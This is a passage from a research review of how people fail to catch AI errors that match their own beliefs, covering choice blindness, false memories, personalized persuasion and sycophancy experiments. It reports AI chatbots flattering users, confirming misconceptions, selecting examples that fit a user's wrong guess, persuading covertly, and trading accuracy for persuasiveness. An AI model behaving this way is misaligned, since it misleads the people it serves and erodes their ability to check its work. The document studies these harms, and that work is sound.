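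The same thing can happen when people rate an AI's answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better AI response in each of 20 pairs, as paid annotators do to provide training data. On four trials per person, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

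One participant had picked an answer that explained why people called Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, they defended an answer that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% figure probably understates how many swaps people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not chosen the response. By the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the trick, including nine who never objected during the task. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the response on the screen. Wu argues that unreported noticing makes no difference to the training data, since an annotator who says nothing still leaves the wrong label in place. Likewise, a user who senses that something is off but accepts the draft leaves the error in. However, paid online participants have less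 reason to object than someone whose name will be on the article.

Participants also may not have cared much which response was better, so their preferences may have been weak or hard to remember. Their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

The experiments measured detection in different ways, but together they show a wide range:

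| What people had chosen | Swaps noticed at the time | Swaps noticed at the time or reported later |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two AI responses | 9% | not comparable |
| The more attractive of two faces | 13% | 30% |
| A rating of a moral principle | 34% | 44% |
| A rating of a current moral issue | 49% | 50% |
| An answer to a logic problem | not reported | 46% to 53% |

A false record in an assistant's memory could get past a user in the same way. If a draft opens with "As you decided last month", the researcher may accept the decision as their own and then think of reasons for it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps affected people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions. An error of this kind might not resemble the user's own thinking at first but come to resemble it as the user adopts it.

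But the swaps in these experiments contradicted what the person had said, so they were not tailored errors. People missed many of them anyway, which shows that people can be poor judges of their own record. It doesn't show that a false record is harder to notice when it fits the person better. Research on false memories addresses that question more directly.

### False memories that fit the person

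*Planting False Childhood Memories* (Pezdek and colleagues, 1997) tested whether people more readily remember an invented event if it fits their background. The researchers read 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students descriptions of five events that had supposedly happened to them when they were eight. Three of the events were real and two were invented, one involving a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish ritual.

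| Invented event remembered | Catholic students (29) | Jewish students (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Catholic ritual | 7 | 0 |
| Only the Jewish ritual | 1 | 3 |

Of the 51 students, ten remembered only the ritual of their own religion, one remembered only the other religion's ritual, two remembered both, and 38 remembered neither. These numbers are small. In a second experiment, 20 people described a real event and two invented ones to a younger sibling or other close relative. The invented events were getting lost in a shopping mall and, less plausibly, receiving an enema. Three relatives falsely remembered getting lost, and none remembered the enema.

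Catholic students may have known enough about Catholic rituals to picture themselves in one. Psychologists explain results like these with the source monitoring framework. When people judge whether something really happened, they consider how vivid it seems and whether it fits what they know. An invented event that suits a person fits what they know, and familiar details from similar occasions may also make it seem vivid.

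Political beliefs seem to have a similar effect. In *False memories of fabricated political events* (2013), Frenda, Knowles and colleagues asked 5,269 people about three real events and one of five invented ones, each with a photograph. About half said they remembered the invented event. People more often remembered events that reflected badly on the party they opposed. Liberals, for instance, were more likely to remember an invented story about President Bush vacationing with a famous baseball player.

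The Association for Psychological Science's *Remember When?* explains that the participants were readers of the online magazine Slate who had chosen to take part, so the figure of one-half may not apply to people in general. They remembered the real events more often than the invented ones. They also thought they were giving their impressions of recent politics, not taking part in a memory experiment, so they were less likely to be looking for fakes.

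Gillian Murphy of University College Cork and colleagues ran a similar study around Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, with 3,140 eligible voters according to SciTechDaily. Almost half reported remembering at least one invented event, and more than a third reported a specific memory of one. Voters on each side were more likely to remember an invented scandal about the opposing campaign. This tendency was stronger among people with lower cognitive ability. A warning that some stories might be false reduced the false memories only slightly.

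The pattern is less consistent for vaccines. In *False memories for true and false vaccination information form in line with pre-existing vaccine opinions*, people were more likely to falsely remember an invented headline about COVID-19 vaccines if it matched their opinion. The planned analysis showed this only for headlines in favor of vaccination, possibly because few participants opposed vaccines. An analysis that combined the groups showed a clear effect.

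Some of these people may not have had a memory at all. Someone who thinks badly of a politician may say they remember a scandal because it sounds likely, much as people more readily accept headlines that suit their politics. Many people in Ireland reported specific memories, which suggests they weren't only guessing, but people can imagine details too. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false memory. An analysis of eight experiments that tried to plant detailed memories of personal events estimated that about 30% of people form one, counting both partial and full memories.

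Beliefs can also affect how people remember something they really saw. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, showed participants the same 87 seconds of footage from a Women's March. Trump supporters recalled more negative acts, such as protesters breaking windows or burning things, than other viewers did, and many of these acts had not occurred. The researchers did not assign people their politics, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

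Most of these studies concern public events that people read about or watched. Only the childhood experiments planted false claims about the participants themselves, and those claims were about events from years earlier. The researcher has typed the number 340 many times, so a plausible false memory is unlikely to replace it. They are more likely to misremember an old decision. Suppose the assistant's draft says the researcher had planned from the start to exclude participants who missed two sessions, when they actually decided this after seeing the data. The researcher usually plans such exclusions in advance, so the claim sounds right, and they may even falsely remember planning this one.

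False claims about the user are therefore probably harder for that user to catch when they fit the user's own patterns. The user is still often the best checker available, though an unreliable one, because a stranger doesn't remember the decision and would need the researcher's dated notes to see that the claim was false.

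## Does personalization make an AI's advice more persuasive?

An assistant can also talk a user into a mistake they would not have made alone. Personalization might make this easier, because the assistant can connect its argument to the user's job, income or plans. Experiments suggest this sometimes works when the details seem relevant to the decision. Matching a user's manner has had no reliable effect on decisions, and personalized political arguments have been little more persuasive than generic ones.

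### Ranking three stocks

The clearest evidence comes from the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who recruited 240 Americans with some investing experience. Each participant saw market data for three real but unnamed drug companies, with arguments for and against buying each, and ranked the three as long-term investments. They then spent up to ten minutes talking to GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again.

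The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. The AI argued for that ranking in the same six steps for everyone, using the same facts about the companies. For half of the participants, it had a profile of their circumstances and values, including age, occupation, income and household, and was instructed to tie every reply to at least one fact about their life. Separately, for half of the participants, it adapted its tone, hedging and reply length to their personality. In every conversation, the AI had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so even the least personalized version could respond to the individual.

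To compare two rankings, x and y, the researchers added up how many places each stock had moved:

D(x, y) = Σ |position in x − position in y|

With three stocks, D is 0, 2 or 4. Movement toward the AI is the distance between the user's ranking and the AI's before the conversation, minus the distance afterwards.

| Outcome | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
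| Average movement toward the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Participants started about 2.65 away from the AI's ranking on average. Those without personal context moved 37% of the way toward it, and those with personal context moved 56%. Personal context roughly doubled the odds of greater movement toward the AI (an odds ratio of 2.04, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 3.38). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds less than doubles the chance.

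The differences in the last two rows are not significant. People noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them, but there was no detectable increase in how correct they rated its advice or how much they trusted it. A company that surveyed users only about trust would have missed the effect.

The AI would have fitted a person's age and income to whichever of the six rankings it had to defend. Those details were therefore no evidence that its ranking suited the person, though they might seem a sensible reason to give its advice more weight.

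Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. With matching, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Average movement toward the AI was almost the same with style matching (1.22) as without it (1.25). Participants noticed the matched style much less than the personal context, so it was a weaker test. An assistant with a researcher's notes can also write in that researcher's own phrases, which is very different from using exclamation marks with an extravert.

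Adapting to a person's state during the conversation might work better, but the evidence is limited. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot that received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. Participants learned only halfway through the study that it could use these signals. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's in 53% of the conversations with the signals and 26% of those without. Along with the signals, the chatbot received extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the instructions may have mattered as much as the signals.

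All of the stock rankings were defensible, so Rahman and colleagues measured influence rather than missed errors. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing errors, using 120 people and an AI that often argued for a worse option. Profiles of people's personality and knowledge did not significantly improve the AI's success at persuading them.

### When personal details are beside the point

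Using the same model, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found in *Personalized to Persuade* that personal references could make an argument less persuasive. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and the assistant argued that they had exaggerated those risks. It used the same prewritten arguments for everyone, but for half of the participants it said it would explain them in terms of their field or hobby, and then used analogies from it. For half of the participants, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

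Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With a neutral assistant, confidence fell about 7 points less when the assistant referred to the participant's background. An assistant that was both personalized and warm was about as persuasive as the plain version. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget went on to reject it, and neither personalization nor warmth had a detectable effect on this decision.

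Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have diluted the argument. The references made the answers about 21 words longer but added nothing about the budget. They may also have looked like an attempt to persuade, especially since the researchers had told these participants that the assistant would use their details.

The two experiments differed in many ways, but how the AI used personal details may explain much of the difference in results. With the investors, it used age to discuss how long they might hold a stock and income to discuss what was at stake. In the flood barrier experiment, it used a participant's hobby only for an analogy. If this explanation is right, an assistant would gain little persuasiveness by addressing the psychology researcher as a psychologist, but might gain more by connecting a conclusion about the treatment to the researcher's plans for the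 next trial.

### Political arguments

Most research on personalized persuasion by AI concerns politics, and its results are mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than messages without personalization. They ran seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, covering marketing as well as politics.

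Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no persuasive advantage from personalization. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, sometimes using up to nine facts about the person, such as their age or party. Generic messages moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points and correctly targeted ones by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts did not detectably help. Messages written for someone with a different profile moved opinions by 3.12 points, significantly less than generic ones.

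Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have reduced people to stereotypes of their group, or that the best argument on these issues may depend little on who is reading. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the result doesn't rule out a benefit from personalization. They think personalization should work better with traits that people consider important to themselves than with demographic facts. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result was not conclusive and said they expected later experiments to find advantages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

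In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested appeals for charity in two experiments with about 650 people each. They report that false personalization made appeals less persuasive in the first experiment, and that personalization made them more persuasive in the second. An assistant that guesses a user's traits wrongly may therefore persuade them less than one that doesn't try to guess.

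The best-known evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a person without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not statistically significant.

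The comparison that tests personalization is between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference, but the researchers had made a calculation error, which they corrected in September 2026. According to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), personal facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The range includes a large benefit, but the experiment was too small to show that the personal facts helped.

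*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, narrows the range, at least for political opinions. It tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The simplest kind of personalization gave the model the participant's opinion and their explanation of it, and others used opinions and demographic facts in training. On average, personalization moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

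Other changes had larger effects than personalization. Telling a model to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer could therefore produce persuasive but generic errors without knowing anything about the user.

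Persuasion may also be much weaker in everyday use than in a single experimental session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some of them, it argued against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when a suitable topic came up, whereas an assistant that drafts a researcher's papers has many chances to repeat the same claim.

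### Closer reading

Personalization can also backfire. A message about readers' own lives gives them a reason to read carefully, which makes them more likely to notice a bad argument. Richard Petty and Duane Wegener proposed in 1998 that matching a message to its reader should therefore help strong arguments and hurt weak ones.

The idea builds on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh arguments and sometimes rely on superficial cues. Yazan and colleagues note that personalization could affect both processes, because familiar details can also make a source seem trustworthy to someone who isn't reading closely.

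A simple calculation shows how closer reading could work in either direction. Let s be the share of readers who examine an argument, a the share of those readers who accept it, and u the share of the other readers who accept it. Then

P(accept) = s × a + (1 − s) × u

As an invented example, suppose careless readers accept 50% of arguments, whether strong or weak, while careful readers accept 80% of arguments they find strong and 20% of those they find weak. If personalization doubles the share of careful readers from 30% to 60%, acceptance changes as follows:

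| How the argument seems on careful reading | Generic message | Personalized message |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Weak | 41% | 32% |

The argument's apparent strength to that reader matters here, not its actual strength. A statistician who examined the step from a nonsignificant result to "no effect" would find it weak, but the psychology researcher would find it strong, so reading more carefully might make the researcher more confident in the error. Careful reading should still help the researcher catch the 430. If so, personalization could protect users from errors that contradict what they know while making errors in their blind spots more convincing.

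That prediction is an extrapolation, because none of these AI experiments compared weak and strong arguments with and without personalization. The stock experiment showed no sign of closer scrutiny. Participants exchanged slightly fewer messages with the AI when it used their personal context (an average of 11.6, against 12.6), although people can think hard about an argument without replying to it. Older research on health leaflets fits the idea better. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which tailored print materials changed health behavior more than untailored ones did. Most health advice is presumably sound, so closer reading should make it more convincing.

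### Correcting a false belief

Personalized persuasion can also weaken false beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which GPT-4 talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

This shows that tailored corrections can work, but not how much the tailoring contributed. Yazan and colleagues point out that every conversation meant to change a belief in that experiment was personalized, so there was no generic correction for comparison. Personalization had a small effect in the political experiments, which suggests that the facts may have caused most of the change in belief.

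However, conversations are hard to keep free of tailoring, because a chatbot with no profile of a person can still respond to the reasons they give for their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what people say, which would not count as personalization in these experiments.

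Information about a user's mistaken habits could therefore help an assistant correct them. An assistant with notes on how the researcher reads nonsignificant results could point out that the trial doesn't rule out a benefit, but the same notes could also lead it to repeat the researcher's mistake and write "no effect".

### Close calls and settled beliefs

Personalization's effects on stock choices and political opinions look more alike when measured on similar scales. Participants in the stock experiment ranked the companies and also rated how likely they were to invest in each one, from 0 to 100. Their rating of the AI's favorite rose by 16.0 points without personal context and by 17.5 points with it. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the plausible range for this 1.5-point difference is roughly −5 to 8 points, so the true difference could be zero or several times the political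 effect.

Personal context led an extra 24 people in 100 to change their ranking of three similar companies but had little effect on their ratings. This could be because a small change in what a person thinks of similar companies is enough to reorder them. Personalization may therefore matter most when the options are nearly equal. A researcher deciding whether to call an ambiguous result promising or disappointing faces this kind of choice, and an assistant that linked the wrong answer to the researcher's next grant application might sway the decision. No experiment has tested this with an answer that was wrong.

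These results are much less informative about people who already agree with the AI. In the stock experiment, 35 of the 240 participants had chosen the AI's ranking before they spoke to it, so they could not move any closer. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people discuss a topic with an AI that either shared or opposed their opinion. Participants rated the AI that shared their opinion as more persuasive, trustworthy and competent, yet it changed their opinions the least.

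## What happens when people work with an assistant that repeats their mistakes?

Experiments on persuasion are a poor guide to how people handle mistakes they already share with an assistant, but three other experiments come closer. In each, people brought their own ideas about a problem to a chatbot, which often built on those ideas even when they were wrong. Many ended up with worse answers or with too much confidence in wrong ones. It is harder to tell how much of this harm occurred because the chatbot's mistakes matched their own.

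### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) planted four errors in each of two programs and asked 24 undergraduates to repair them. One program trained a machine-learning model to predict people's incomes, and the other trained one to judge the quality of wines. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They wrote down what they thought was wrong with a program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with help from a chatbot.

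Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which a separate model had inferred with the help of the correct solutions. The agreeable chatbot was told to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The corrective chatbot had no such instructions, and the list alone led it to point out mistakes. For example, the wine model was too simple to capture the patterns in its data. If a student thought it was too complex, the agreeable chatbot would help simplify it further, while the corrective one would point out the mistake.

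The researchers measured how much of the gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one each student had closed. On average, students closed 49% of the gap with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% figure was not significantly different from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant.

Students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after the conversation, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). On statements they had initially got wrong, their ratings moved toward the truth with the corrective chatbot but did not move significantly in either direction with the agreeable one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but these ratings show more clearly that it left them in place. The chatbots differed mainly in their effect on students' confidence,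 since the number of statements students judged correctly did not differ significantly between them. The agreeable chatbot seemed to do less harm to students who already used chatbots often.

Two of the researchers labeled each stretch of work in the session records to study overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Students asked misconceived questions and followed advice about equally often with both chatbots, but they spent significantly more of their time following wrong or irrelevant advice with the agreeable one. One student struggled for several turns to run code for a problem the program didn't have, and said afterward, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

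The definition of overreliance exaggerates this difference. A stretch of work counted as overreliance only if the chatbot had confirmed a misconception, which the corrective chatbot seldom did. The performance scores don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not realize that one chatbot was flattering their ideas. In interviews, 12 of them said they had noticed no difference between the two, and the other five mentioned only things like tone or formatting. Students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they were, although they thought the corrective one had offered more alternative ideas and improved their model more. Some who did notice a difference attributed it to their own questions. Another student ignored the corrective chatbot's accurate warning about a fault in the income model,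 and rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

The sessions were short and involved few people. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to endorse than it might normally get. The list of misconceptions probably made both chatbots more extreme than ordinary assistants.

The agreeable chatbot's mistakes were tailored errors because they came from each student's own misconceptions. But the corrective chatbot answered the same questions more accurately, so the experiment compares tailored errors with corrections rather than with untailored errors. Equally bad advice unrelated to the student's beliefs might have done just as much damage, or the student might have spotted it at once.

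### Wrong choices that return as advice

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by importance in imaginary survival scenarios. Participants first ranked the items alone, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to agree with anyone. They compared both rankings with experts' rankings, which they did not show to the model.

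Participants' first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average. For each additional wrong item in a participant's first ranking, GPT-4o's recommendations contained 0.26 more wrong items (plausible range 0.05 to 0.48). Participants who started with worse rankings therefore received worse advice, although they needed good advice the most.

The researchers also calculated what they call error carryover, the share of a participant's wrong items that the advice repeated. If someone had chosen three wrong items and GPT-4o recommended two of them, carryover was two-thirds. Final rankings were less accurate when carryover was higher. When the advice repeated all of a participant's wrong items rather than none, the final score was an estimated 0.09 lower, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts. The score for the advice itself was 0.39 lower, which is almost inevitable because repeating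 wrong items makes the advice less accurate.

This pattern doesn't prove that GPT-4o copied its users. Because it was trained on what people write, GPT-4o might have recommended some of the same items without seeing anyone's ranking. The researchers could have checked by asking it to rank the items on its own. A participant who argued hard for a wrong item might also have both led GPT-4o to recommend it and kept it in the final ranking. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model can copy users without trying to please them, because it tends to reuse whatever is prominent in the conversation.

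Halfway through, all participants watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned specific ways to avoid sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Compared with the general tips, the specific training reduced by about three-quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put an item in exactly the same wrong position as the participant (odds ratio 0.26, plausible range 0.09 to 0.73).

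The training did not detectably reduce carryover in general, but the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the training could have done anything from halving the odds of carryover to more than doubling them. Final rankings did not detectably improve either, which is not surprising if the assistant mostly kept recommending the wrong items, even when it moved them lower, such as from second place to fourth.

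### True examples that mislead

An assistant can also strengthen a user's mistake using only true statements, by choosing examples that fit it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically why this would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what they see.

Suppose a user has seen some data, d₀, and considers several hypotheses, giving each a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one, h\*, and tells the assistant about it. The assistant replies with an example, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

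p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis gains probability if it made the example likelier than its rivals did.

If the examples are a fair sample of the world, updating on them leads the user toward the truth. In the long run, the user comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the examples, which is the true one if the user has considered it. A sycophantic assistant instead samples from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples one would expect if the user's guess, h\*, were right. A user who doesn't know this updates in the same way and becomes more confident in the guess without good reason.

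The game in Batista and Griffiths' experiment provides an example. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. Say the player gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Also suppose that one in ten sequences under the true rule happens to go up by two. These figures are invented. If the assistant offers 8-10-12 because it fits the player's guess, the player's belief in the wrong rule becomes

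(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

Another such example raises it to 99%. With fair examples, a sequence such as 2-8-14 would soon rule the guess out:

| Examples seen | Belief in the wrong rule, with examples chosen to fit it | Average belief in the wrong rule, with fair examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 94% | 9% |
| Two | 99% | 1% |

Some players will guess correctly, and the sycophantic assistant will choose examples to fit their guess too. Imagine 100 players who all start with these beliefs, 60 of whom tell the assistant the wrong rule and 40 the right one. After one example, the 60 are 94% sure of the wrong rule. Of the other 40, about 36 see a sequence that rules it out, while four happen to see one that goes up by two and also become 94% sure of it. The average belief in the wrong rule is then 64 × 0.94 / 100, or 60%, exactly where it started. Batista and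 Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, provided that people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think them:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where E is the average over users and examples. As a group, the players are no closer to the truth, but every one of them is more confident. After many examples, nearly all of them are certain of whatever they first guessed.

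Like the user who trusts an echo, these players are wrong only in assuming that the assistant chose its examples independently. Checking the examples wouldn't help, because they all follow the rule. Similarly, an assistant might show the psychology researcher the trials in which the treatment failed and leave out those in which it worked. The researcher could look up every trial on the list and find no error.

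In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1. In each round they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and the model then showed them another sequence. Its instructions varied between groups:

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
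| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to GPT-5.1's default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Another group played with a model instructed to be enthusiastic and make players feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Players who used GPT-5.1 with its default behavior had results similar to those of players given examples deliberately chosen to fit their guesses.

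About 70% of the people who saw random sequences failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so most had at least learned that something was wrong. Among those who used default GPT-5.1, 94% failed and confidence rose slightly. People who feel surer of their answer than before have little reason to look it up or ask a colleague, as they might if they doubted it.

People shown random sequences found the rule more often than people using default GPT-5.1, by 24 percentage points (plausible range 13 to 34), but Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. They had planned to compare sequences chosen to fit a person's guess with sequences chosen to break it, and found no significant difference in how often people discovered the rule. More people also left the random group early. In that group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences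 fitted their guesses. If a sixth of the random group had quit without finding the rule, its success rate would still have been about 25%.

The game also suits the theory unusually well, because people typically guess a narrower version of the true rule, and the model can keep offering examples that fit both the guess and the rule. People spent about five minutes on it and had nothing at stake.

Warning users that an assistant may be sycophantic may not be enough to protect them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user could still become dangerously confident in a false belief even when the chatbot never invented facts, or when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. A user who knows about the sycophancy still can't tell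 which answers it has affected.

### Compared with no assistant

None of the three experiments included people who worked without AI, so they can't show whether an agreeable assistant is worse than no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes this comparison, and its results are much more reassuring.

In one study, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes about some decisions and made the others alone. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. The conversations still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and they improved accuracy by 0.12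 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful facts from the chatbot despite its slant. A chatbot that devotes 38% of its points to the other side still mentions things the user hadn't thought of. They also suggest that people discount a level of flattery they are used to. Choices converged more among participants who used AI at least weekly, which fits Bo and colleagues' finding that sycophancy harmed frequent chatbot users less. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, choices converged less but still did not move significantly further apart than without AI.

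This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy doesn't ruin most decisions, but weaker evidence about errors that fit a user's settled beliefs. The participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, on problems they had just read. Accuracy can also rise on average even if it falls among those who leaned the wrong way. A researcher who has read "not significant" as "no effect" for years is probably harder to persuade, and may never prompt the assistant to mention another interpretation.

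### How users rate agreeable assistants

Users could protect themselves by abandoning an assistant that agrees too readily, but many seem to like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about, while others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

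Batista and Griffiths report that these participants trusted the sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. They also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with sycophantic AI left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes. Those participants rated the sycophantic responses as higher quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. The bias ratings are the most worrying for error checking because they suggest that users don't recognize the slant.

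Users may give lower ratings to an assistant that resists them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

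In that study, the accuracy scores came from a standard test, while the ratings came from conversations about matters such as a four-day working week, on which reasonable people disagree. Participants were therefore not knowingly choosing wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, which participants may have disliked more than its disagreement.

People also like agreement only up to a point. Naveed and Fain told two versions of an assistant to be sycophantic, and neither got significantly better ratings than the ordinary version. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Ordinary assistants may already agree about as much as most users want.

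However, people's ratings of an assistant don't reliably show how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic assistant but did not make them less susceptible to it.

Developers could have a reason to make assistants agree with users even if users didn't enjoy it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is in their field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers toward what users already believe. It does best by exaggerating how far answers differ from users' beliefs if users check all answers at the same rate. This result is theoretical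 and isn't evidence that any company does this, but it shows how users' sensible habit of checking whatever looks odd could give developers a reason to favor errors that look normal to those users.

### Experts whose errors match the AI's

None of these studies measured how many of an assistant's errors people catch when the errors resemble their own. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) came closer. In it, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images, this time with predictions from an AI model that were accurate for about half the images.

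The researchers estimated how much weight the experts' final answers gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's prediction. They looked only at cases where the expert had been wrong at first and was still wrong at the end:

| AI's prediction | Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the same direction as the expert, and within 15 points of their estimate | 0.25 | 0.60 |
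| More than 15 points from the expert's estimate | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts seemed to follow the AI more when it shared their error. A ten-second countdown made them rely on the AI more in general, but weakened the link between the AI's agreement with them and their acceptance of its advice. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen this link.

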